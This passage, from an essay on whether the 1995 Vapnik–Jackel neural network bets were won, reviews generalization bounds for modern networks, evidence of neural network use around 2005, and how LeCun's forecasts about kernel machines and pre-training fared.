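*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with obtaining such a bound in 2017, for a three-layer network trained on MNIST. They searched for the Q that made the bound as small as possible. Their guarantee covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, whereas engineers normally use one fixed set of weights. Other researchers have since obtained non-vacuous bounds for larger networks, often with a similar limitation. One for Llama 2, a large language model from Meta, applies to a compressed version that stores each weight in two bits,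 so a weight can take only four values, and it need not hold for the original model.

Large language models are hard cases because they have billions of parameters. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses the smaller problem of bounding how well a prompt chosen on a few examples will work on new ones. Even here, there are so many possible prompts that a standard bound can be vacuous. Researchers are also extending the approach to newer kinds of training, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

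*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives figures for how much such a bound can guarantee. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss rises by one bit each time the probability of the correct token halves.

| Model | Loss from guessing at random | Proven bound | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 bits | 14.84 bits | 7.37 bits |
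| Gemma-2B | 17.97 bits | 13.60 bits | 6.43 bits |

For GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, random guessing gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 50,000. The bound guarantees a typical probability of about 1 in 29,000, while the measured figure is about 1 in 165. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing. The result is better for Gemma-2B, the larger of the two models, which goes against the old expectation that more parameters must mean a worse guarantee. But a guarantee only slightly better than guessing falls far short of explaining why these models work.

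### Whether Jackel would win today

Jackel would still lose on the strict reading if the deadline were 2026, because non-vacuous bounds tend to be far from the measured performance or to apply to a modified network. Testing a network on examples it has not seen gives a far better estimate of its error rate. With 10,000 test images, a measured error rate of 0.8 percent is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But Dziugaite told Communications of the ACM that a test result, though precise, is "essentially silent" as an explanation, while theories that ignore the details of the data cannot explain deep learning in practice. She thought a satisfactory theory would have to lie between the two.

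The loose reading is closer to being met. There are now good explanations of why some very large models do not overfit, and proofs that training succeeds in some idealized networks. Jackel could reasonably claim that this is more than Breiman had in 1995. But the explanations are strongest for models that don't learn features, and researchers disagree about how far they apply to networks that do. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents it as a puzzle that networks generalize well even though the class of functions they can learn is not simple. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Communications of the ACM that the hidden preference for simple solutions might be hard to find, like a needle in a haystack, or might not exist ("the needle is not there").

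The same disagreement appears in the comments under *the paper that killed deep learning theory*. One commenter compares the field to physics before the Second World War, which could explain only a small part of how the sun works but was building the tools to explain more. The commenter adds that the failure of the VC dimension should not count against newer theories, some of which can reproduce how well networks generalize on MNIST. The post's author replies that physicists of that time understood the sun better than theorists now understand deep learning, because they knew what it was made of and how it produced energy. Theorists of deep learning have found regular patterns in how performance improves with size, but have only a rudimentary idea of how training produces capable systems. The author became slightly more optimistic after talking to the commenter and reading more of the newer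 work.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about a future theory, but they write that understanding "remains primitive" and that the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago. Their optimism comes partly from simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. For example, if one removes the nonlinear step from every unit and makes some assumptions about the data and the starting weights, the equations show that training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks often learn in a similar order, from simple to complex.

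They expect a theory resembling physics that would predict how networks behave on average, and they put accurate predictions of that kind ahead of rigorous bounds for the worst case. Hinton said the bet required conditions and bounds, so Jackel could still lose the dinner to Vapnik if a theory convinced everyone but lacked the bounds.

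## Whether anyone still used 1995-style networks in 2005

Vapnik owed a dinner if even one person still used big neural networks in 2005. Certainly more than one did, so it is more useful to ask what kinds of use had survived. A bank might have had an old machine with a neural network inside it, an engineer might have chosen a network for a new product, and a researcher might have written about one for a leading conference. Neural networks fared much better in old machines like the bank's than in papers at leading conferences.

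It is also unclear how much a network could change and still count as "like that", the phrase Hinton used in paraphrasing the bet. On a narrow reading, it had to use the design and training method of 1995 and be about the same size. A wider reading would also include much larger networks of the same design.

### Checks, cards and speech

The clearest example of a network that stayed in use came from Jackel's own department. NCR, which supplied equipment to banks, sold check readers built around LeNet-5. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues reported that these machines were reading millions of checks, although their paper's abstract gives the rate as several million a day and its introduction as millions a month. LeCun later estimated that the system read between 10 and 20 percent of all US checks in the early 2000s. After he moved to New York University in 2003, he was still giving the 10 percent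 figure in the present tense.

All these numbers come from LeCun, who helped build the system. He told Mitchell that AT&T's break-up had cut the researchers off from the business that sold the readers, so his percentages may be rough. This hardly matters for the bet, because even if they were ten times too high, the machines were still reading at least one check in a hundred. Their design was also close to that of 1995 networks, since the technical work was basically complete in 1996.

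A better objection is that the owners of these machines may not have known what they were using. A bank could buy a check reader in 1997 and still be running it in 2005 without having any opinion about neural networks. According to LeCun, the patents on convolutional networks went to NCR in the break-up, and nobody there knew what a convolutional network was. The patents, which did not expire until 2007, may also have discouraged other companies from building such networks, though LeCun gives no example of this.

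Less detail is available about other products. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial systems for reading printed or handwritten characters used some kind of multilayer network trained with backpropagation. They did not give a percentage, and they were writing seven years before 2005. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, the lecture in which he showed the bets, Hinton says that backpropagation was still quite widely used in the late 1990s for practical applications such as detecting credit card fraud. He names no company, and a fraud detector probably resembled a digit reader only loosely, because its input would be a list of facts about a payment rather than an image that small filters could slide over.

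Speech recognition is weaker evidence still. In a hybrid recognizer, a neural network scores each basic speech sound that a short, moving window of audio might contain. A second program then searches for the sequence that best fits both the scores and what is known about the language, for example that a Q in English usually precedes a U. LeCun described this method to Mitchell because his group's check reader handled strings of characters in much the same way. But neither he nor Hinton names a speech product that was using a neural network in 2005, and Hinton describes speech as a task on which the networks would "eventually" be a big win.

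Researchers were at least still using such networks for face detection. In an August 2006 talk, *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, LeCun listed it with handwriting and object recognition as tasks on which convolutional networks and similar designs beat kernel machines. His claim was about accuracy and doesn't establish that anyone was selling a face detector that used such a network.

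### What data miners said they used

Some evidence comes from outside neural network research. KDnuggets, a website for professional data analysts, regularly asked its readers which methods they used and let them tick several.

In KDnuggets' *Poll Results* (2003), a third of voters said they regularly used neural networks, three times as many as used SVMs. In KDnuggets' *Deployed Data Mining Techniques* (2004), voters reported which methods they had used in a successfully deployed application. This poll is the closest to a measure of use in products, but it had no time limit, so a system from 1998 would count. KDnuggets' *Data Mining Techniques (Feb 2005)* (2005) is the poll nearest the deadline, and KDnuggets' *Data Mining Methods* (2006) followed a year later.

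| Poll | Voters | Neural networks | SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 212 | 75 (35%) | not on the list |
| 2003, regular use | 213 | 71 (33%) | 24 (11%) |
| 2004, deployed applications | 173 | 45 (26%) | 33 (19%) |
| February 2005, frequent use | not given | 61 votes | 31 votes |
| April 2006, frequent use in the past year | 176 | 31 (18%) | 31 (18%) |

For February 2005 the site published only the total of 784 votes. Voters ticked an average of 3.6 methods in 2003 and 3.2 in 2006. If the 2005 average was between those two, about 220 to 245 people took part, of whom 25 to 28 percent used neural networks and 13 or 14 percent used SVMs. About twice as many of these voters therefore used neural networks as used SVMs, Vapnik's method, in the year when nobody was supposed to be using neural networks.

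The trend, however, favored Vapnik. *Popular data mining techniques* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2005) listed neural networks among the methods that had lost popularity and SVMs among those that had gained it. Piatetsky-Shapiro edited the site and later, as Piatetsky, interviewed LeCun. By April 2006 the two methods were level. If neural networks had kept losing points at the rate they did between the 2003 and 2006 polls, their share would have reached zero in about 2009. From these figures alone, a reader in 2006 might have thought that Vapnik's only mistake was setting the date too early.

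KDnuggets said that its 2003 poll should not be considered scientific, since the voters were whoever chose to answer, and the wording changed from year to year. The worst problem for the bet is that the site did not ask how big the networks were or how people trained them. A bank analyst predicting which customers will leave might use a neural network with a few dozen inputs and a few hundred weights, probably trained with backpropagation, but that is hardly a big network. The polls are good evidence that practitioners still used the general method, but poor evidence about networks the size of LeNet-5.

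### A new digit reader at Microsoft

Patrice Simard, who had worked on digit recognition in Jackel's department, was at Microsoft by 2003. There he helped build a network that was large by 1995 standards and very close to the old design. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt tested it on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. They wrote for engineers who faced a confusing variety of neural network methods in the literature and in industry, which suggests that companies had not abandoned neural networks.

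Their network takes an image of 29 by 29 pixels. Five 5-by-5 filters slide over it in steps of two pixels and produce five 13-by-13 maps. Another 50 filters turn those into 5-by-5 maps. A layer of 100 units then takes input from all the maps, and ten output units give a score for each digit. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights, which start at small random values.

LeNet-5 follows the same plan, with some extra components. It shrinks its maps by averaging over small blocks, whereas the Microsoft filters skip every other position. Simard and colleagues also tried common refinements, including weight decay and momentum, which carries part of each weight adjustment over into the next, but dropped them because they did not help. They replaced the squared difference with cross-entropy, an error measure that penalizes confident wrong answers heavily, and networks trained faster with it in their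 experiments.

Tangent prop, one of the techniques they did without, was largely Simard's own idea from Bell Labs. LeCun explained to Mitchell that it trains a network to give the right answer and to keep that answer steady when the image rotates or shifts slightly. It does this by pushing the derivative of the output with respect to those changes towards zero. By 2003 Simard could get a similar effect with less mathematics by making distorted copies of the training images for the network to learn from.

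The distortions were the main novelty. To make one, the program picks a random sideways and vertical shift for every pixel. These shifts would break up the digit if applied directly, so the program first smooths them until neighbouring pixels move almost together. It then scales them up and calculates the new image. The result looks like the same digit in slightly different handwriting. Simard and colleagues meant the distortions to imitate the small, uncontrolled movements of the muscles in a writer's hand.

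Trained with these elastic distortions, the network got 0.4 percent of the test digits wrong, or about 40 out of 10,000. This was half of LeNet-5's error rate and the best result they knew of. With only simpler distortions, such as shifts and rotations, it got 0.6 percent wrong, the same figure they quote for the best SVM trained on distortions of that kind. They report no SVM trained with elastic distortions, so the comparison doesn't show that the network would have beaten one.

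The results of Simard and colleagues show how well a 1995 design could do with more data and computing power. They compared their results with similar experiments from eight years earlier, which dates those to 1995. They suggested that the improvement came from using cross-entropy and from computers having become about 30 times faster, which let them go through the training images hundreds of times.

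If each filter in the second layer draws on all five maps from the first, the network has about 133,000 adjustable parameters, only roughly twice as many as LeNet-5. They doubled the second layer to 100 filters and found no improvement, so they had no reason to build a larger network for MNIST.

This was the choice of one team, led by a former Bell Labs researcher, so it does not show that the design had spread. Simard and colleagues conceded that convolutional networks had never been popular with engineers. They blamed the difficulty of programming them, and much of their paper explains a simpler way to do it. They proposed using the network to read faxes and handwriting on tablet computers, but reported no product that did so. Still, they were recommending a 1995-style network for new work two years before the deadline.

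### The research conferences

Vapnik's best case is that leading machine learning researchers had stopped using neural networks. Some of the best evidence comes from Simard and colleagues, because they wrote in 2003, before anyone knew neural networks would make a comeback. They began their paper by saying that neural networks had fallen out of favour in research over the previous five years, and mentioned that having the term in a paper's title was correlated with rejection at NIPS. They published their own results at a conference on document analysis.

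Later recollections agree. Hinton told his students that by the end of the 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had stopped working with backpropagation because they believed SVMs had replaced it. In *neural nets*, a page of notes with reflections from about 2016, Shalizi remembers neural networks "virtually disappearing" from the NIPS proceedings. In *Yann Response*, LeCun says that machine learning researchers stayed away from them for more than ten years. He told Mitchell that conferences rejected most of his and his allies' papers until about 2007, when there were enough sympathetic reviewers.

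Hinton and LeCun had a stake in this account, because those rejections went against them and a story of long neglect makes their later success more impressive. But Shalizi had no such stake, and the 2003 paper was written before that success, so it is fair to conclude that neural networks had become rare at the top conferences.

Such networks were rare, but some researchers still used them and wrote the papers that reviewers rejected. In his 2006 talk, LeCun described a convolutional network that recognized toy animals, people, planes, trucks and cars from pairs of photographs. It had 90,857 adjustable parameters, and backpropagation trained all its layers together. The network was a research project at a major university, and its design would have been familiar to Jackel's colleagues.

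The same talk includes a table of MNIST results that lists LeNet-5 itself, with an error rate of 0.8 percent and the label "LeCun 2005 Unpublished". Strictly speaking, Vapnik therefore lost the dinner bet, because LeCun was still training the old network in the year by which Vapnik had predicted nobody would be using it. Vapnik might reasonably have objected that the network's inventor shouldn't count.

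### Jackel wins the dinner

If use means running in products, the check readers alone are enough for Jackel to win easily, even if the bet required networks almost identical to those of 1995. There are doubts about LeCun's figures for how many checks the machines read, but it is very unlikely that they read none.

Jackel also wins if only new applied work counts, although by less. The Microsoft network closely matches the 1995 networks in design and training, but it was one project. The polls suggest that perhaps a quarter of data miners were using neural networks in early 2005, and most of those networks were probably small. It would be an exaggeration to say that engineers in general were choosing large convolutional networks.

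In leading research, whether Vapnik won depends on how strictly one reads "nobody". LeCun and a few others were still using neural networks, so he loses if the word is taken literally. If he meant that hardly any serious machine learning researcher would be using them, he was right, and that would have been a bold forecast for a researcher in 1995. He could have won a bet that only a small share of NIPS papers would use them.

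Widening "like that" to include larger networks makes little difference. The Microsoft network had about twice as many parameters as LeNet-5, and LeCun's toy recognizer about one and a half times as many, so neither was too large to count even on the narrow reading. Vapnik could argue on a technicality that "big" means big for its time, and that these networks no longer qualified. Sixty thousand weights made a big network in 1995, but perhaps not in 2005, when computers were much faster. That reading fits poorly with a bet about networks "like that", which makes 1995 the standard of comparison.

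Hinton's paraphrase does not limit the bet to research, which supports reading "using" in its ordinary sense, where it covers banks and engineers as well as researchers who publish conference papers. On that reading, Jackel clearly won.

### From LeNet-5 to the 2012 network

The thousandfold increase in size came after the deadline. The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in the ImageNet contest in 2012 kept most of the old design. It used small filters with shared weights, reduced the resolution in stages, and ended in fully connected layers. It learned from labelled images, using backpropagation to calculate the gradients for all the layers at once.

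| | LeNet-5 | Simard and colleagues, 2003 | ImageNet winner, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32, grey | 29 × 29, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Adjustable parameters | about 60,000 | about 133,000 | about 60 million |
| Training images before distortion | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1.2 million |
| Way of shrinking the maps | averages nearby values | skips every other position | takes the largest nearby value |

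Hinton told his students that in the 1990s computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. The table shows only a twentyfold increase in training images from LeNet-5 to 2012. But each colour image contains about 150 times as many numbers as a digit image, so the total amount of data grew far more.

The most important change in technique was to the units. Backpropagation multiplies a gradient by the slope of each unit it passes through. The older units had an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends, so many of those slopes are small. If they average one half, a gradient that passes back through seven layers shrinks by a factor of 128 from this alone, and the first filters hardly learn. The gradient is also multiplied by the weights, and Hinton says that researchers in the 1990s typically made the starting weights too small. The 2012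 network used rectified linear units, which output zero if their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself if it is positive, so their slope is 1 whenever they are active. This mattered much more with eight layers of weights to train than it had for the shallower digit readers.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular others. They brought back momentum and weight decay, which the Microsoft team had found unnecessary. Their winning network did not use unsupervised pre-training, in which each layer first learns something useful from unlabelled data, although LeCun told Mitchell that he, Hinton and Bengio had all been convinced that very deep networks would need it.

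The effect of the new techniques is hard to separate from that of size, since the faster units helped to make the size practical. But another convolutional network, also trained quickly on graphics chips, had already won several image recognition contests without rectified linear units or dropout, though none of those contests was as large as ImageNet.

That fits Sutskever's account of the project in *Ilya Sutskever*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He says he expected backpropagation to work and mainly doubted whether there would be enough computing power to train a big enough network. Then Krizhevsky wrote extremely fast code for training convolutional networks on graphics chips. Sutskever adds that he hardly worried about having more parameters than the theory seemed to allow.

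## What proponents predicted about which methods would win, and why

Proponents of neural networks also predicted which methods would do best, usually giving reasons but no dates. Neither wager was about this. Four of the clearest predictions come from 1995, 1998, 2006 and 2007. LeCun is an author of all four, so they reflect his opinions much better than those of proponents in general.

### A forecast with Vapnik's name on it

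In 1995, Le Cun and colleagues, including both bettors, published a comparison of methods for recognizing handwritten digits. They trained and tested each method on MNIST and calculated how much computation it would need on an ordinary workstation.

| Method | Test error | Time to read one digit | Memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar training images) | 2.4% | 1 second | 12 MB | none |
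| Fully connected network | 1.6% | 0.1 seconds | 0.49 MB | 7 days |
| SVM | 1.1% | 2 seconds | 11 MB | 10 days |
| LeNet-5 | 0.9% | 0.04 seconds | 0.24 MB | 20 days |

LeNet-5 had a lower error rate than the SVM, but it had also trained on distorted copies of the digits. LeNet-4, a smaller convolutional network that trained without them, got 1.1 percent wrong, the same as the SVM. The lowest error rate, 0.7 percent, came from adding the scores of three LeNet-4 networks, again with the help of distorted copies. Once trained, the networks had a clear advantage in speed and memory use. LeNet-5 ran about 50 times as fast as the SVM and needed about 2 percent of the memory, although it took twice as long to train.

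In their conclusions, the eleven researchers wrote that many methods can be respectably accurate when there is plenty of data, and that trained networks run faster and need less space than methods that store examples. They predicted that the networks' advantage "will become more striking as training databases continue to increase in size".

This is most naturally read as a forecast about speed and memory, since it comes straight after a remark about them. An SVM classifies a new digit by comparing it with stored training examples, about 25,000 in this case, and it tends to store more as the training set grows. A network stays the same size unless its designer enlarges it. So the testable forecast is that, with more training data, an SVM will need more and more time and memory compared with a network of similar accuracy.

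Vapnik could sign that without conceding that networks would make fewer mistakes. The paper also describes the accuracy of his method, the SVM, as remarkable because it used no knowledge of the geometry of images, and says improvements were expected because the method was new.

### Learning instead of hand design

LeCun and colleagues repeated the forecast almost word for word in 1998, although SVMs had improved a lot in the meantime. A standard SVM still needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read a digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. But Burges had found a way to use far fewer stored examples, which cut the operations to 650,000, only about 60 percent more than LeNet-5, with an error rate of 1.1 percent. Another, slower SVM had matched LeNet-5's error rate of 0.8 percent. The claim in the paper's abstract that convolutional networks outperformed every other technique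 therefore depended on a combination of three LeNet-4 networks, which misread ten fewer test digits, a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

Their main forecast was more general. Recognition systems at the time usually had two parts: a feature extractor, which engineers designed by hand for each task, and a classifier, which learned from examples. LeCun and colleagues thought engineers could build better systems by "relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed heuristics". They expected this shift to continue as training data became plentiful, computers got faster and researchers understood learning algorithms better. Put as a testable claim, a system that learns its features will beat the best system with hand-designed ones, given enough data and computing power. They did not say how much would be enough.

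Their own results gave mixed support. A fully connected network with 300 hidden units got 4.7 percent of the test digits wrong, but only 1.6 percent when a hand-coded program first straightened the slanted ones. LeNet-5 did better still without any straightening, but its designers had built their knowledge of images into its filters. They acknowledged this, writing that no learning technique can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task. In practice, they were recommending that engineers put their knowledge into the design of the network instead of into a list of features.

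The check reader is an even less clear example. LeCun and colleagues wanted to train all its parts together, so that each would learn to reduce the errors of the whole system. On 646 machine-printed business checks, the new system read 82 percent correctly and 1 percent wrongly, and rejected the rest. The older system had read 68 percent correctly and also 1 percent wrongly. But LeCun and colleagues attributed the gain to a bigger network, more training data, better use of the rules for writing amounts, and easier tuning. Training the parts together mattered little, because it adjusted only a small subset of the parameters. The system also still used hand-written rules to cut amounts into characters, including one that dropped imaginary lines from the top of the image and let them slide along the edge of the ink.

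### Kernel machines and photographs of toys

LeCun made the boldest of the forecasts on a slide from August 2006, where he wrote, "We will not solve the perception problem with kernel machines", meaning SVMs and their relatives. He called them "glorified template matchers" and said they would need too many templates to cope with complicated changes in an object's appearance. On the same slide he credited Hinton with the conjecture that nobody would solve perception without first working out how to train deep architectures, which have several successive learned layers.

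He didn't say what would count as solving perception, so the claim as worded is almost impossible to test. A narrow version is that an SVM working directly on pixels will make many more errors than a network with several learned layers when position, lighting and background vary. A broader version is that no classifier with a fixed kernel will end up as the best method for hard recognition tasks, even with good hand-designed features.

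LeCun's evidence was about the narrow version of the prediction. His group had photographed ten toys in each of five categories, from 162 viewpoints and under six kinds of lighting. They used half the toys for training and the other half for testing, so a program had to recognize a truck it had never seen. On plain backgrounds, the SVM got 11.6 percent wrong and the convolutional network got 5.8 percent wrong.

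For a harder set, a program shifted, rotated and rescaled the toys, changed their brightness, and placed them on busy backgrounds with other toys around the edges. Images with no toy in the middle made up a sixth category. The set had 291,600 pairs of images for training and 58,320 for testing. Since the six categories were equally common, guessing would be wrong 83 percent of the time. The SVM was wrong 43.3 percent of the time and the network 7.8 percent. LeCun wrote "OUCH!" on the slide and added that the SVM's convex loss and VC bounds "don't seem to help".

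He then removed the last layer of the trained network and trained an SVM on the features that the remaining layers produced. The combination got 5.9 percent wrong, less than the network alone. The SVM evidently classified very well once something else had learned the features.

### MNIST by method

The same talk includes results on MNIST that are much less favorable to networks. This is a selection.

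| Method | Knowledge of images it uses | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | none | 1.60% |
| Network with two hidden layers | none | 1.53% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | none | 1.40% |
| Hinton's network with unsupervised pre-training | none | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 | shared local filters | 0.80% |
| LeNet-6, a larger version | shared local filters | 0.70% |
| LeNet-6 with a pre-trained first layer | shared local filters | 0.60% |
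| Best SVM | shifted copies, straightened digits | 0.56% |
| Simard's convolutional network | shared local filters, elastic distortions | 0.40% |

Among the methods that use no knowledge of images, the SVM beat the better of the ordinary networks in 2006 by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 digits out of 10,000. Le Cun and colleagues had put the uncertainty in error rates on this test at about 0.1 points, so it is fairest to call this a tie. Adding a second hidden layer also barely improved the networks' results.

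### What a fair reader could conclude in 2006

A fair reader could have accepted the narrow claim. Luck can't explain a gap between 43.3 and 7.8 percent on more than 58,000 test pairs, and poor tuning could explain it only if the SVM was tuned very badly. The SVM program came from engineers at NEC, so it was not a careless version written by neural network proponents.

The experiment was weaker evidence for the broader claim. People who used SVMs for photographs usually designed features first instead of using raw pixels, and LeCun did not test an SVM with such features on the toys. His group had also designed both the photographs and the network, and there were only 25 toys to learn from, all photographed under similar conditions.

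His reason, depth, was also in doubt. The convolutional network differed from the SVM in its several learned layers, but also in the small filters it applied across the whole image. The MNIST results suggested that the filters accounted for much of the advantage, because ordinary networks, which lacked them, did no better than the SVM. Hinton's pre-trained network, with 0.95 percent error, was the best evidence that depth could help by itself. A careful reader in August 2006 would have chosen a convolutional network for cluttered images, kept using SVMs for data without a spatial layout, and waited for a comparison with hand-designed features.

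### The argument against templates

The following year, Bengio and LeCun (2007) set out the reasoning behind the slide in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*. They called kernel machines "little more than souped-up template matchers". They described learning algorithms that build many layers as "a promising avenue for scaling machine learning towards AI", a much more cautious forecast than LeCun's earlier one.

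An SVM that has stored the training examples x₁ to xₙ calculates a score for a new image x as

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where training sets only b and the weights α. With the popular Gaussian kernel,

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²),

so a stored example has a noticeable effect only if the new image is close to it, pixel by pixel. Closeness of this kind can be misleading. Bengio and LeCun point out that a capital U has more pixels in common with an O in the same place than with another U a few pixels to the side. On a cluttered photograph, most of the pixels belong to the background, so the kernel mainly compares backgrounds.

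Suppose a pattern consists of two small shapes, each of which can appear in any of 1,000 places. A template matcher needs an example of each of the million combinations. Small detectors that each respond to one shape in one place can cover the same combinations with only 2,000 detectors. Every further source of variation, such as lighting or background, multiplies the number of examples the template matcher needs. The testable claim is that a machine with a fixed kernel of this type will need a rapidly growing number of examples as objects vary in more ways, while a deep network will need far fewer.

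Bengio and LeCun also give the example of determining whether a string of d bits contains an even number of 1s. If the templates are strings of bits, a machine with a Gaussian kernel needs at least 2^(d−1) of them. For 20 bits that is 524,288, half of all possible strings. A circuit that combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, needs only 19 simple gates.

The 20-bit example and the two-shapes example are better arguments for learning features, or for making them local, than for stacking many layers. Bengio and LeCun mention that 21 templates are enough for 20 bits if the templates don't have to be training examples. A machine with those templates is still shallow, because it has only one layer of learned features. The two-shapes example also needs only one layer of small detectors.

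The case for depth rested on results about logic circuits. For any number of layers, some functions that a small circuit can compute with one more layer need an exponentially larger circuit without it. Theorems about circuits can't settle whether recognizing a truck resembles computing those functions, and the question remains open. Bengio and LeCun wrote that they believed perception required functions with many twists and turns, and they offered results on recognizing toys as evidence.

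They also give timings for the toy experiments that allow a rough test of the 1995 forecast about computing requirements. The SVM took about 32 times as long as the network to classify a new pair of images after training on 24,300 pairs, and 55 times as long after training on 291,600. The network's advantage grew with more data, as the eleven Bell Labs researchers had predicted. But it less than doubled while the training set grew twelvefold, and the larger set was also more cluttered, so the timings support the forecast only modestly.

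### Hand-designed features win a round

LeCun's slides from March 2009, *Learning Hierarchies of Invariant Visual Features*, include the comparison missing in 2006. They give results on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs from the web in 101 categories such as beavers, cellphones and wheelchairs, with only 30 training images per category. An SVM with hand-designed features, which summarized the directions of edges in small patches, classified 66.2 percent of the test photographs correctly. An ordinary convolutional network got 26 percent right, and LeCun again wrote "OUCH!", this time about his own method.

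The SVM result dated from 2006, about the same time as his forecast. SVM entries were still winning the ImageNet contest in 2011, so anyone who had taken the slide as advice about photographs of everyday objects would have used the weaker method for about five years.

Proponents could reasonably answer that the 1998 forecast was conditional on plentiful data, and about 3,000 photographs are not plentiful. Bengio and LeCun had also conceded that hand-designed features with a standard classifier often give quick results from a small number of labelled examples, although they called this strategy "defeatism". But they never said how many examples would be enough, so they could have given the same answer after any defeat. The forecast was not really tested until ImageNet, where learned features beat hand-designed ones by a wide margin in 2012. That result also supports the broader claim about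 kernel machines.

### Why proponents thought pre-training was necessary

Proponents were much less successful at predicting how researchers would train deep networks. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun expected these networks to need unsupervised pre-training before backpropagation adjusted all the layers on labelled examples.

Bengio and LeCun wrote that networks with many layers had generally performed no better than those with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. A common explanation was that training from random weights got stuck in poor local minima or on plateaus, where the error hardly changes in any direction. LeCun also blamed gradients that shrink on their way back to the first layers. He worried about symmetry too, because different units in a layer have to learn different things, but nothing in an ordinary network determines which unit learns what.

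Pre-training was supposed to give backpropagation a better start. In one version, an encoder turns an image x into a list of features, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training reduces

‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖²,

which requires no labels. The features then become the input to the next layer, which trains in the same way. After all the layers have had their turn, backpropagation adjusts them together on labelled images. If a layer has more features than the image has pixels, it can simply copy the image and learn nothing, so LeCun's group forced most of the features to stay close to zero.

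A testable form of the hypothesis is that a network with many layers will do worse than a shallower one unless it first trains on unlabelled data. Bengio and LeCun already knew that convolutional networks were an exception, because these had five to seven layers and trained well from random weights. The two suspected that shared weights and an uneven structure made the difference, but admitted that there was no definitive explanation.

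### What pre-training gained

The most impressive case is Hinton's fully connected network, which with pre-training got 0.95 percent of the MNIST digits wrong, compared with 1.53 percent for a network without it, a difference of 58 digits. Those two networks may have differed in other ways, but Bengio and LeCun cite experiments that compared the same architecture with and without pre-training, after trying many layer sizes, and pre-training still reduced the error significantly. Training each layer in turn on labels instead gave worse results. Bengio and LeCun suggested that a layer that learns from labels too early throws away information that later layers could have used.

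The gain was smaller for convolutional networks. LeCun reported that pre-training only the first layer of LeNet-6 lowered its error rate from 0.7 to 0.6 percent, a difference of ten digits. Bengio and LeCun reported that, with elastic distortions added, pre-training lowered the error rate from 0.49 to 0.39 percent. These were record results at the time, and a researcher who wanted the lowest possible error had good reason to use pre-training. But LeNet-6 was already 99.3 percent correct without pre-training, so these gains were weak evidence that deep networks needed it.

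The Caltech-101 results cast more doubt on the hypothesis. LeCun reported that an ordinary convolutional network reached 26 percent accuracy, and that pre-training the filters on unlabelled images raised this to 54 percent. But with no pre-training, the network reached 60 percent after two simple changes, which were taking the absolute value of each filter's output and adjusting for differences in local contrast. It did so even though it had roughly 750,000 parameters and only about 3,000 training photographs.

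Taking the absolute value probably helped because the network then averaged the results. A filter may give a positive output where an image goes from dark to light and a negative one where it goes from light to dark. Averaging these outputs can cancel them and erase the edges, unless the network takes their absolute values first. If so, part of the apparent problem with training from random weights was a flaw in the design of the units.

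LeCun's best result was 67.2 percent, so pre-training could account for at most about 7 of the 41 points between the ordinary network and the best one. He seems to have noticed this, since he added "(or so we thought)" to his remark that a network has too many parameters to learn features from labels alone.

### Training without it

Three years later, the ImageNet winner did not use unsupervised pre-training, and LeCun told Mitchell that the hypothesis had turned out not to be useful. He said that with rectified linear units, proper normalization and a few other tricks, one could train a deep network from beginning to end without pre-training, which he called a surprise. This account is more convincing than many of his other recollections because he was admitting a mistake that he and his closest allies had made.

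Rectified units helped by keeping gradients from shrinking, and the starting weights mattered for a similar reason. LeCun and colleagues had warned in 1998 that learning is slow if the starting weights are too small or too large. They divided the range of the weights by the number of inputs to the unit. This is right if the inputs rise and fall together, but if they are independent, the divisor should be the square root of that number. With 100 independent inputs, the 1998 rule makes the weights ten times too small. A network with few layers can recover from this, but in a deeper one the signal shrinks again at every layer. This fits Hinton's later remark that researchers in the 1990s had usually made the starting weights too small.

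There was also more labelled data. ImageNet had about 1,200 training photographs per category, 40 times as many as Caltech-101. Unlabelled images can supply missing information when labels are scarce, but they had less to add when there were so many labels. It is hard to separate the effect of more data from that of better units, since the 2012 network had both. The 60 percent on Caltech-101 shows how much the design of the units could contribute even with very few labels.

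Proponents were right, though, that very deep networks were hard to train. LeCun told Mitchell that gradients still vanished or exploded when researchers stacked many layers, until residual networks solved the problem in 2015. These networks have connections that skip over a few layers, so each group of layers only has to learn a correction to its input. This change to the wiring, which did not involve unlabelled data, let researchers train dozens or even hundreds of layers.

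### The return of unlabelled data

A proponent could reply that the hypothesis was only early. LeCun told Mitchell how pre-training on unlabelled data became the standard method for language. Google's BERT removes some words from a text and learns to predict them, while OpenAI's GPT models learn to predict the next word. In both cases, the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and the trained network is useful for many other tasks. LeCun called this self-supervised learning and described it as "the present and the future".

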